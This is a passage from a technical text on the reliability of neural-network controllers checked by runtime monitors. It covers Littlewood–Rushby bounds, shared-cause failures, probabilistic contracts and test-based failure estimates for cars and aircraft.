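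At the highest level of degradation, positions could be wrong by 60 m in each direction and speeds by 2 m/s, with the errors chosen to hide danger. Both filters calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions and speeds. The action filter then applied a barrier condition to the network's choice, while the observation filter gave the network this situation as input and did not constrain its choice.

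The action filter made almost no difference. The observation filter, set to allow for 70% of the maximum error, reduced near mid-air collisions from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02. The average minimum distance between aircraft rose from 250 m to 375 m. Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the action filter's short time horizon. Their barrier condition covered only the next second, so the filter interrupted manoeuvres that the network had learned to use to resolve conflicts over many seconds.

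Filtering actions worked for Rober and colleagues, so Zongo and Wei's result does not show that it is generally ineffective. Zongo and Wei designed their barrier function by hand and added it to a network trained without it. Their filter could choose among only three actions.

With the observation filter, near mid-air collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when satellite navigation worked perfectly, presumably because aircraft reacted to dangers that did not exist. Chance may explain part of this rise, since it amounts to about two versus about eight in 100 runs per setting. The filter's allowance for error also has to match the actual errors. When it allowed for only 10% of the maximum, it gave little protection once the degradation reached a quarter of its highest level. The tests also assumed that every aircraft's heading was correct, and false headings could make a head-on approach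 look like a harmless crossing.

Unlike an action filter with a valid barrier function, the observation filter alone does not guarantee safety, because safety depends on how the network responds to the dangerous input. The braking car could use both methods. With an estimated gap of 36 m and a possible error of 2 m, it would give the braking network a gap of 34 m and then check the network's command against the limit of −5.57 m/s². The network could brake early and smoothly, and the check would still catch a command that was too weak.

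## Calculating the risk when the constraint or its monitor may be wrong

A check on the network's commands can fail because of a programming error, a faulty sensor or a hazard the engineers overlooked. To judge whether the car is safe enough, engineers need to estimate how often a dangerous command will get past the check. Multiplying the network's failure rate by the check's failure rate usually gives the wrong answer. For example, if each fails in one situation in 1,000, multiplying gives a rate of one in a million, but the true rate is usually different. A similar calculation is valid if the check is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all.

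### Hard inputs are hard for both channels

Suppose a car has two separately developed obstacle detectors and brakes if either one detects something. Each misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall, and all the misses involve obstacles in front of a low sun. These make up 1% of all obstacles, and each detector misses 10% of them. Even if the misses are independent within this group, both detectors miss 1% of it, which is one obstacle in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the detectors' overall miss rates.

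In general, the probability that both channels fail is

P_A × P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where P_A and P_B are the channels' average failure probabilities. θ_A and θ_B describe how likely each channel is to fail on a particular input. Their covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.000099, almost the whole total. Engineers rarely know the covariance, so measuring each channel separately does not give them the failure probability of the pair.

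Experiments have confirmed that independently written programs do not fail independently, but two channels can still help a great deal. Littlewood and Rushby point to Airbus flight control systems, which had apparently had no critical failures where they used diverse software. But such a record takes years to accumulate, and engineers need an estimate before the system goes into service.

### Sizewell B and the possibly perfect channel

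The alternative calculation grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system's software has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests the system's hardware. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the software was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to be shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

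The two researchers, one of whom worked on this assessment, proposed asking how likely the secondary system was to contain any design fault, rather than how often it would fail. They call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates, and "possibly perfect" if engineers can give a credible probability for this. If the secondary system had a 1% probability of being imperfect, the probability that both systems fail on a demand would be at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, before allowing for shared causes. The 1% is illustrative, and the calculation excludes hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better.

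A channel is perfect if it never fails critically, even if it violates some minor requirement. A formal proof is strong evidence of perfection but does not guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, thoroughly verified software. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection, and the engineers then have to replace the channel.

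### The proof, line by line

In a car or an aircraft, the learned component operates continuously and a monitor watches it. Let A be the network and B the monitor. F_A is the rate at which the network violates the safety condition, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would miss at least one possible violation. Suppose for now that both numbers are known. The proof considers a very short time t, and the vertical bar means "given that":

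1. P(undetected failure) = P(A fails and B misses it)
2. ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
3. = P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
4. = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
5. = F_A × t × P_B1

Line 1 is the definition of an undetected failure. Line 2 holds because a perfect monitor misses nothing, so a monitor that misses a failure must be imperfect. This line makes the result cautious, since it treats an imperfect monitor as if it missed every failure. Line 3 is the definition of conditional probability. Line 4 needs independence, because it says that the network is no more likely to fail at this moment if the monitor has a fault somewhere. Line 5 inserts the two known numbers. Dividing by t gives the result:

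rate of undetected failure ≤ F_A × P_B1.

Line 4 would be false for two ordinary channels, because a failure of B suggests that the present input is hard, which makes A more likely to fail too. But an imperfect monitor is imperfect whether the input is easy or hard, so its imperfection gives no information about the present input. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing balls from two urns, one containing every demand the system could meet and the other every program the developers could have written for channel B. A draw from one urn does not affect a draw from the other.

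### When the network and the monitor share data

Line 4 can hold even if engineers tuned the monitor on the network's training data. A finished network is a fixed function, so it has one failure rate under given operating conditions. If engineers know that rate, finding a fault in the monitor does not change it. But they have to measure the rate with the monitor connected, because the monitor's interventions affect which situations the car gets into.

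Nobody knows the rate exactly, and shared data can then make the product far too low. The engineers used the same recordings to train the network and to set the monitor's allowance for errors in the estimated gap. Suppose there is a 1% chance that these recordings contain almost no children.

| | Sound recordings (99%) | Defective recordings (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network failures per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
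| Probability that the monitor is imperfect | 10⁻³ | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| Bound on undetected failures per hour | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected failures per hour. The correct average, in the last row, is about 80 times higher because the network and the monitor perform badly in the same case. Engineers can avoid this shared weakness by deriving the monitor's limits from physics or setting them with separately collected data.

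The bound is no help if the monitor is a neural network, because nobody can credibly claim that it will never fail. P_B1 is then 1, and the bound is F_A. The same is true of an error allowance from conformal prediction with a miss rate of 0.1%, since engineers expect it to fail occasionally. In the braking car, the part that could be perfect is the program that takes a gap and a speed, calculates the allowed commands and compares them with the network's proposal. Errors in the gap itself need a separate term.

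### Shared causes

Littlewood and Rushby add a rate M1 for failures caused by anything the network and the monitor have in common, such as a sensor:

rate of undetected failure ≤ M1 + F_A × P_B1.

F_A and P_B1 now exclude these shared causes. Suppose the network fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, the monitor has a 10⁻³ probability of being imperfect, and shared sensors cause 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The bound is then 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 91% of it comes from the sensors. Cutting the monitor's probability of imperfection to a tenth would lower the bound by 8%, while halving the sensor failures would lower it by 45%.

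Littlewood and Rushby expect M1 to be much smaller than F_A. That is doubtful for a car whose monitor uses the gap estimated from the network's own camera. If the camera software overlooks a pedestrian, the monitor calculates its limit as if the road were empty. Suppose the car would have 10⁻⁴ failures per hour without a monitor, and 90% of them involve overlooked obstacles. M1 is then 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the monitor prevents only about 10% of the failures. If the monitor measured the gap by radar instead, only obstacles missed by both the camera and the radar would count towards M1.

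Training data can also be a shared cause. In the example with the defective recordings, the engineers could include the defect in M1 at 0.01 × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The remaining product is then about 10⁻⁸, and the total is correct again. But they can only do this if they have thought of the defect.

Aviation shows how much M1 matters. Its usual limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which can be derived from the hours a fleet flies. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If there are ten critical systems with ten catastrophic failure conditions each, none of the 100 conditions should occur more than about once in 10⁹ hours. A shared sensor that fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour exceeds this limit a thousandfold, even if the monitor is perfect. Aircraft guidelines nevertheless recommend monitors, and suggest that a system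 needing level A, the highest level of assurance, can consist of a level C main channel and a level A monitor.

For systems that act on demand, such as Sizewell B's, the corresponding bound is

probability of failure on demand ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

where P_B is now the probability that channel B is imperfect. C is the probability of a fault common to both channels, including a misunderstood safety requirement. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. British assessors often refuse to accept any figure below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, however good the evidence, because some doubt about such faults always remains. Better channels then make little difference. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵.

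### False alarms and errors in the constraint

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. The bound for such false alarms has the same form:

rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + F_B2 × P_B2.

M2 is the rate of false alarms from shared causes, such as a dirty sensor that falsely shows an obstacle. P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause false alarms, and F_B2 is the rate at which such a fault would cause them. With M2 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, F_B2 = 10⁻³ per hour and P_B2 = 10⁻³, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

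If c1 is the cost of an undetected failure and c2 the cost of a false alarm, the total risk per hour is at most

c1 × (M1 + F_A × P_B1) + c2 × (M2 + F_B2 × P_B2).

Suppose an undetected failure is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless emergency stop. If one such stop counts as one unit of harm, the earlier failure figures give the car a risk of 0.101 units per hour without the monitor. With the monitor, undetected failures contribute only 0.0011 units per hour, so the monitor is worthwhile if it causes fewer than about one needless stop in ten hours. If a false alarm were as harmful as an undetected failure, as it might have been when the instruments went blank on American Airlines Flight 903, the limit would be one false alarm in 10,000 hours.

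However, the monitor on Flight 903 worked as specified, and the mistake was in the condition it checked. Littlewood and Rushby treat such mistakes as a question of reliability, not as part of the probability of imperfection, because a condition may indicate danger well in some situations and badly in others. A monitor that brakes for a plastic bag because the constraint requires it is still perfect in their sense, so engineers have to count these stops separately, such as in road trials. In this example, one such stop every five hours would already outweigh the monitor's benefit.

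The constraint can also be too permissive, for example because it ignores traffic behind the car. If this caused 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, the real accident rate would be about ten times the calculated 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The formula would not reveal the omission, but accident reports and near misses in road trials could.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

The proof treats F_A and P_B1 as known, but assessors only have beliefs about them, based on tests, proofs and experience. To find the expected failure rate, they have to average the product of the two over all the values they consider possible. This equals the product of the averages only if the two beliefs are independent. But an assessor who sees the network fail in tests may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and then trust the monitor less too.

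Littlewood and Rushby argue that a link between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels can only come from something the channels have in common. For Sizewell-type systems, they assign a probability C to the worst case, in which channel A always fails and channel B is imperfect. They make C large enough to cover the link and treat the beliefs as independent otherwise. This is easy to apply, but it combines the real risk of a shared fault with the assessor's difficulty in separating the two beliefs. They concede that it may therefore be too pessimistic for systems that need extremely low failure rates. They expect beliefs about a network-like main channel and a simple monitor to be easier to separate, but that argument is weaker if both were tuned on the same data.

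Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, do not assume that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that channel A's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that channel B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴. The chance that at least one of these claims is false is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however the beliefs are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁸, the product of the two bounds.

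The rule does not limit the failure probability in the remaining 15%, so the average can still be high. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which an assessor has 95% confidence in each of two claims, 10⁻⁵ for channel A and 10⁻² for channel B. In the worst case, the average failure probability is about 5%, because both channels could be useless whenever the claims are false. If the assessor is also certain that the true values do not exceed 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, the average is at most 5.2 × 10⁻⁶. A modest limit that the assessor is sure of can therefore lower the worst-case average more than a stricter claim that the assessor partly doubts.

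Their example uses a weaker notion than perfection. Tests without a failure cannot distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails extremely rarely, so they call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is at most some tiny number ε. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, ε = 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. If P_B is now the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect, the system's failure probability is at most

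ε × (1 − P_B) + P_A × P_B.

The second term is the earlier product. The first covers the case where channel B is quasi-perfect but still fails, under the cautious assumption that channel A fails at the same time. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and the claims in the previous example, the bound is 1.99 × 10⁻⁷ with 90% confidence. But ε limits how low the bound can go. With ε = 10⁻⁴, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, about eleven times the bound for a possibly perfect channel. An ε small enough for the reactor's lifetime can therefore be too large for this calculation to give a useful bound.

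Tests can support quasi-perfection even if the assessor has stated only a few prior beliefs. But with equally limited beliefs about perfection, in the worst case no number of successful tests raises the assessor's confidence. Even quasi-perfection can require a very large number of tests. In one illustration with ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound on P_B fell only from 0.78 to 0.74 after 100,000 demands without a failure, but to 0.00014 after ten million.

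*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems as evidence. When an assessor cannot claim that either channel is perfect, Littlewood and Povyakalo start from the assessor's probability that the dependence between failures is "not worse than independence". Popov criticises the perfection-based bounds in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examining what they assume about how the channels' failure probabilities relate to the system's.

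### Contracts that hold with some probability

A car has more parts than a network and a monitor, and several of them may sometimes fail to meet their contracts. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (Pinto, Corso and Schmerling, 2023) describes this problem for an aircraft that steers itself to the runway. A network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Tests can show only that the network is accurate enough with some probability, and only for the conditions tested. Engineers must then work out what this implies for the whole aircraft.

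A probabilistic contract states how likely a component is to deliver its guarantee. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, proved that two such probabilities multiply if separate, independent sources of randomness affect the components. If perception and brakes each meet their contracts with probability 0.9, both do so with probability at least 0.81. If the sources are not independent, engineers can use a weaker rule that always holds:

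P(both contracts hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The probability that at least one contract fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, here 0.1 + 0.1, so both hold with probability at least 0.8. When failures are rare, this bound is close to the result of multiplying the probabilities that each contract holds. For ten components whose contracts each hold with probability 99%, multiplying gives 90.4% and the bound is 90%.

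A car needs both perception and brakes, so it is better if they fail on the same occasions than on different ones. The opposite is true of two redundant detectors. The weaker rule allows for the worst case, in which perception and brakes never fail together.

### ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that applies this rule automatically. Engineers describe the system's components, their contracts and the range of situations to simulate. They can support each contract with simulated tests, a formal proof checked by the program Lean, or an explicit assumption. The tool then calculates a guarantee for the whole system and lists the evidence behind it. It multiplies the confidence levels, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Adding the error probabilities instead would remove this requirement and barely lower the overall confidence,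 since two results at 99.9% confidence give 99.8% either way, to one decimal place.

The first case is a simulated car that must stay more than 5 m behind the vehicle ahead. The car uses the median of three distance measurements, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers are assumed to guarantee that the radar is accurate to within 0.1 m for vehicles at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser to within 0.1 m in clear weather. If both guarantees apply, two of the three measurements are within 0.1 m of the truth, so the median is too, however inaccurate the camera is. This proof covers about 35% of the situations, so all the testing can go to the other 65%.

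The second case is a simulated drone that flies along a wall and must stay at least 1 m from the wall and the floor. Proofs and assumptions about its sensors and its response to wind cover 53% of the situations. Vin and colleagues compared this approach with testing alone, giving each eight hours of simulation.

| Case and method | Simulated runs | Runs that violated the tested contract | Guaranteed probability | Confidence |
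|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, tests without the sensor proof | 3,594 | 220 | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Car, tests with the sensor proof | 3,643 | 197 | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone, tests only | 1,752 | 0 | 99.61% | 99.9% |
| Drone, tests and proofs | 1,738 | 0 | 99.81% | 99.9% |

With the sensor proof, the car's perception meets its contract with probability at least 95.59%. Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes meet theirs with probability at least 99%, so the rule gives 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. The safety filter does not reduce this figure, because they proved in Lean that it always orders full braking when the measured distance is too short. As in the calculation with M1, the remaining risk comes from the parts around the filter. Writing the car's Lean proofs by hand took considerable time, but the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes, and Lean checks a proof the same way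 whether a person or an AI wrote it.

However, the car's results contradict each other. In the tests without the sensor proof, perception met its contract in only 93.88% of runs, which is below the 95.59% that the tool guarantees with the proof for the same range of situations. With so many runs, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If all the violations came from the 65% of situations outside the proof, the first set of tests should have had about 130, but it had 220. This could happen if the simulated sensors sometimes broke the guarantees that the proof assumes. Using part of the testing budget on situations the proof already covers would expose such an error.

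Both cases are simplified. The car's camera, for example, is modeled as the true distance plus random noise, rather than as a neural network. The guarantees apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Even in simulation, the car's guarantee allows a violation in about one run in 18.

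## Estimating failure probabilities from tests and operation

Most figures in such calculations, including the network's failure rate and the rate of shared sensor failures, come from counting failures in tests or in operation. If n trials produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. Engineers therefore need about 30,000 failure-free trials to show that a component fails on at most one demand in 10,000. If one trial fails, they need about 47,400 trials in total.

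A component that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the test. If its true failure probability is 10⁻⁴, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 10⁻⁵ the chance is 74%, so developers need a component about ten times less likely to fail than required to have a good chance of passing.

### Test sizes and the 10⁻⁹ target

For a system that operates continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials.

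| Required limit per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time for 100 vehicles running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to estimate failure probabilities by testing down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined an aircraft system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies of the system would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure.

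Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could shorten the test by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from accident statistics and an assumed number of failure conditions. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, roughly 10% of which involved aircraft systems. That is about four system-related accidents per ten million hours, and the safety objective became less than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the requirements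 for Concorde limited the combined probability of all catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁷ per hour. British regulators found it impractical to add up every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each an equal 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA applies the 10⁻⁹ figure only to "statistically controllable" causes and does not treat it as a target for the accident rate. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Under the fail-safe principle behind these rules, no single failure, however unlikely, should lead to a catastrophe. An unchecked network whose wrong command could crash the aircraft would violate that principle even if its measured failure rate were very low.

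A constraint can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If the monitor that enforces it has a 10⁻⁴ probability of being imperfect, the product bound reaches 10⁻⁹ per hour when the network fails at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Showing that the network meets this rate takes 300,000 hours of testing, compared with 3 billion to show 10⁻⁹ by testing alone. The evidence for the monitor's 10⁻⁴ comes from its simplicity and its proof.

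The probability of failure from shared causes, such as errors in a gap estimate that both the network and the monitor use, must stay below the target by itself, so engineers cannot reduce testing for these causes.

With a constraint, testers can also measure how close the system comes to violating the proof's assumptions, rather than only counting crashes. The braking proof may assume that the estimated gap is never more than 2 m too long and that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s². If testers record an overestimate of 1.9 m or a stop at 6.1 m/s², engineers can see that the margin is nearly gone before any crash occurs.

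### What a failure count assumes

The zero-failure formula requires independent trials. A camera that takes 30 images per second records 30,000 in under 17 minutes. Suppose the car passed 300 obstacles in that time and photographed each one 100 times. Images of the same obstacle are so similar that the engineers have only about 300 independent trials, so the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. They can detect this problem by checking whether the error in one image predicts the error in the next. They can largely avoid it by counting each obstacle or journey as one trial.

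The trials must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) defines the failure probability as the total probability, in operation, of the inputs the network gets wrong. Suppose a network fails on 1% of images taken on rainy nights and on 0.001% of all others. If rainy nights make up 0.1% of the tests but 5% of the driving, the failure probability is about 0.002% in the tests and 0.051% on the road.

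If no kind of input is more than k times as common in operation as in the tests, the failure probability in operation is at most k times that in the tests. For rainy nights k is 50, so the limit in this example is 0.1%. There is no such limit for conditions missing from the tests. Engineers can look for a mismatch by comparing the weather, lighting and locations in the vehicle's logs with those in the test set.

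The failure rate per hour also depends on the number of demands per hour. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that misses one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times per hour in a city with one obstacle per minute, and 0.001 times per hour on country roads with one obstacle per hour.

Error bounds from split conformal prediction require only that the examples be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A gradual change, such as dirt building up on the camera, violates this condition, and the bound then no longer limits the miss rate on new images. To look for a trend, engineers can check when the largest errors occurred. If the ten largest of 1,000 errors all fall among the last 100 examples, the order almost certainly matters, because this would happen by chance less than once in ten billion times.

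A count of failure-free trials applies only to the version of the network that engineers tested. Retraining can change the network's output on any input, including those it used to get right, so the count restarts at zero. Comparing checksums of the installed and tested weights detects a swapped network, but not a new camera or worn brakes, which need their own checks.

Wrong labels can hide failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises stop signs. The network may miss at most 0.2% of them without giving a warning, and the engineers want 99.99% confidence in this. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the network passes if it misses fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64.

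Kläs and colleagues add the whole label error rate to the failure rate because images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the network too. In the worst case, the test misses a failure on every wrongly labeled image. If 0.2% of labels were wrong, no test result could show that the network meets the requirement. Engineers can estimate the label error rate by having several people label the same images, although they can all make the same mistake.

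Finally, the guarantee holds only if developers do not use the test data for tuning. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 30,000 trials and keep one that passes. If every version has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, compared with 5% for a single version. Dividing the 5% among the 20 versions restores the guarantee but requires about 60,000 trials. Developers who change the training data after looking at the failures have also used the test set for tuning. A clearly higher failure rate when the final version is tested on a second, untouched set reveals the problem.

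### Leaving the operational domain

These bounds cover only inputs from the operational domain. Let p be the upper bound on the failure probability inside the domain, and q the probability that people use the system outside it. Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails outside the domain, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything it might meet there. The total is then

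P(failure) ≤ p(1 − q) + q.

(The shortened form they print beside this sum is wrong and would give a failure probability of more than 99% in their own example.)

In the example from Kläs and colleagues, the domain is public roads in Germany. A car may leave that domain by crossing into France, or the authorities may redesign the stop sign so that conditions in Germany no longer match it. Engineers estimate q from fleet data and expert judgment, and Kläs and colleagues assume a value of 0.0005. The estimate rises over time as signs and traffic change, so engineers have to update it.

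The next table gives the highest value of p that meets the overall limit of 0.2%. In each row, the engineers account for one more factor.

| Included in the calculation | Limit on p with perfect labels | Limit on the measured rate with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the domain | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Run-time detection of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
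| Detection of foreign roads by GPS | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The third row assumes that a run-time check flagged 85 of about 200 failures in testing. At 99.99% confidence, this shows only that the check detects at least 30% of failures. The fourth row assumes that half of all use outside the domain happens abroad and that GPS detects 99% of those cases.

More sophisticated detectors compare new images with the test images and warn if the new ones look unfamiliar. Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms inside the domain, but not what share of out-of-domain inputs it catches, because they have no representative sample of those inputs. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors but leaving them out of the calculation.

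The term q dominates when the requirement is strict. If a car leaves its domain in one use out of 1,000, no amount of testing inside the domain can show a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. A constraint can help because its assumptions may hold over a wider domain than the network's. For example, French road signs do not affect stopping distance, so if the brakes and the gap measurement work equally well in France, the braking constraint still prevents collisions with stationary obstacles there. But it does not make the car stop at a sign the network has missed.

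### From one decision to a whole journey

The probability of at least one failure during a journey is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the individual steps. If each step fails with probability 10⁻⁴, a journey of 1,000 steps has at most a 10% chance of failure, or 9.5% if the steps are independent. If each decision counts as a step, a car that makes two decisions per second completes 1,000 steps in just over eight minutes.

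The aircraft system in Butler and Finelli's study processes ten inputs per second. To keep its failure probability at 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, the system must have a probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of failing on each input.

Real failures tend to come in runs, because a camera dazzled by the sun in one image is usually still dazzled in the next. If failures always come in runs of 20, the same average of 10⁻⁴ per step gives only about a 0.5% chance of any failure in 1,000 steps. But a run of 20 lasts ten seconds, and a car can hit an obstacle in that time, whereas it might recover from a single failure. The average failure rate per step is therefore a poor measure of safety. Counting each whole journey as one trial accounts for both how rarely runs occur and how much more dangerous they are than single failures.

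### Should assessors treat a learned model as a statistical model?

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets numerical limits for random failures such as broken components, and expects developers to prevent software faults through a careful development process. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that learned models do not fit this division. Training resembles fitting a line to data points, so the fitted parameters contain random error and the resulting decisions have an error probability. They conclude that part of the limit for dangerous random failures has to be allocated to the model.

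Braband and Schäbe use the example of a classifier that labels objects "left" or "right" from a single measurement. At the lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels, a system may fail on at most 10% of demands. They allow half of this 10% for the hardware and half for the classifier. Suppose calling a left object "right" is dangerous, and the measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution. If the engineers knew the distribution's mean and standard deviation exactly, they could set the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and the classifier would mislabel 5% of left objects.

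In practice, they have to estimate both numbers. Braband and Schäbe therefore divide the classifier's 5% into 2.5% for misclassification and 1.25% for each of the two estimates being worse than its confidence limit. With 100 training examples, the threshold has to be about 2.56 estimated standard deviations above the mean. The classifier then labels more right objects "left", which is the cost of having so few data. (The formulas in the study print the confidence limits for the means the wrong way round, which would make the result too optimistic.)

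Kläs and colleagues think a numerical target makes sense even though a trained network is deterministic and its faults are systematic, like those of other software. They argue that some faults are very likely to remain and that engineers can estimate how often those faults will cause failures. Butler and Finelli had made a similar point about ordinary programs, which fail at random because their inputs arrive at random, even though the software is fixed. These arguments support Braband and Schäbe's conclusion, but not their sharp distinction between learned models and other software.

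A more practical objection to a single budget for random hardware failures and network failures is that they combine differently. A broken sensor in one car is usually independent of the sensors in other cars. Every car in a fleet has the same network, so an unfamiliar road sign can make them all fail on the same day. A second copy of the network in each car would not help, because it would fail on the same sign. A single budget gives the right average but does not show this difference, so engineers have to analyse common causes separately.

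The example is also much simpler than a camera network, because the engineers know the shape of the distribution. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge this and challenge researchers to solve a slightly harder problem, which is to give a safety argument for a classifier of points in a plane when the underlying model is unknown.

Some bounds hold for any data distribution, but those based on training error can be extremely weak. Delseny and colleagues calculate that a network of moderate size could require 10¹⁵ training examples to guarantee that its training error is within 10⁻⁵ of its true error. Because the network is already fixed when it is tested, about 300,000 failure-free trials on fresh data are enough to show an error rate below 10⁻⁵. However, it is hard to obtain fresh data that represent real operation.

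According to Braband and Schäbe, a model does not need a full assessment if either its failures have no critical consequences or a sufficiently simple conventional system checks all its dangerous decisions and blocks harmful reactions. The second case describes a constrained component. Delseny and colleagues conclude that if a model's error rate is well above the acceptable risk, more rigorous development will not solve the problem, and the system needs an independent safeguard.

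### What survives distribution shift

When conditions change, a failure rate estimated from earlier tests may no longer apply, but the worst-case loss bound from the constraint remains valid as long as its own assumptions hold. Adaptive conformal methods preserve a weaker, statistical guarantee by adjusting the error allowance during operation.

After each step, the system checks whether the latest error exceeded the allowance. Let e be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The method then updates a working miss rate αₜ:

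αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − e),

where α is the chosen long-run miss rate and λ determines how fast the method adapts. A lower αₜ means a larger allowance for error. If αₜ falls below zero, the allowance becomes infinite, so no error can exceed it and αₜ rises again. This means αₜ can never fall below −λ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of misses ≤ αT + (α₁ + λ)/λ.

With α = α₁ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, there are at most 205 misses in 1,000 steps. This bound does not assume independence, exchangeability or a fixed distribution. But the system needs the size of its error after each step, and a car cannot compute that error if it never obtains the true gap.

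The bound does not limit the chance of a miss at the next decision. After a long period with few misses, αₜ may have risen to 1. Each miss lowers it by 0.04, so 25 misses can occur in a row before the allowance becomes infinite. At two decisions per second, that is 12.5 seconds, long enough for a car to crash while the long-run average is still on target.

The 2026 safety filter by Huriot and colleagues uses this method to decide when to switch to a learned fallback. They tested it on a simulated car that steers by camera and compared it with a filter that switches at a fixed threshold, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each setting. The network that scores safety rated an average of 140 steps per run as unsafe with the fixed threshold. With their adaptive filter, the average was 54 for α = 0.5, 36 for α = 0.2 and 20 for α = 0.1.

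The fixed threshold alone cut the number of goals reached per run from 5.9 to 1.2, so most of the adaptive filter's performance loss came from filtering itself. The share of unsafe steps can also differ from α. At α = 0.5, the theorem allows misses on about half the steps, but the network rated only about 5% of them as unsafe. Engineers who need a particular limit on unsafe steps have to measure them separately, preferably with a sensor that does not depend on the same network.

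### Testing the constrained component in closed loop

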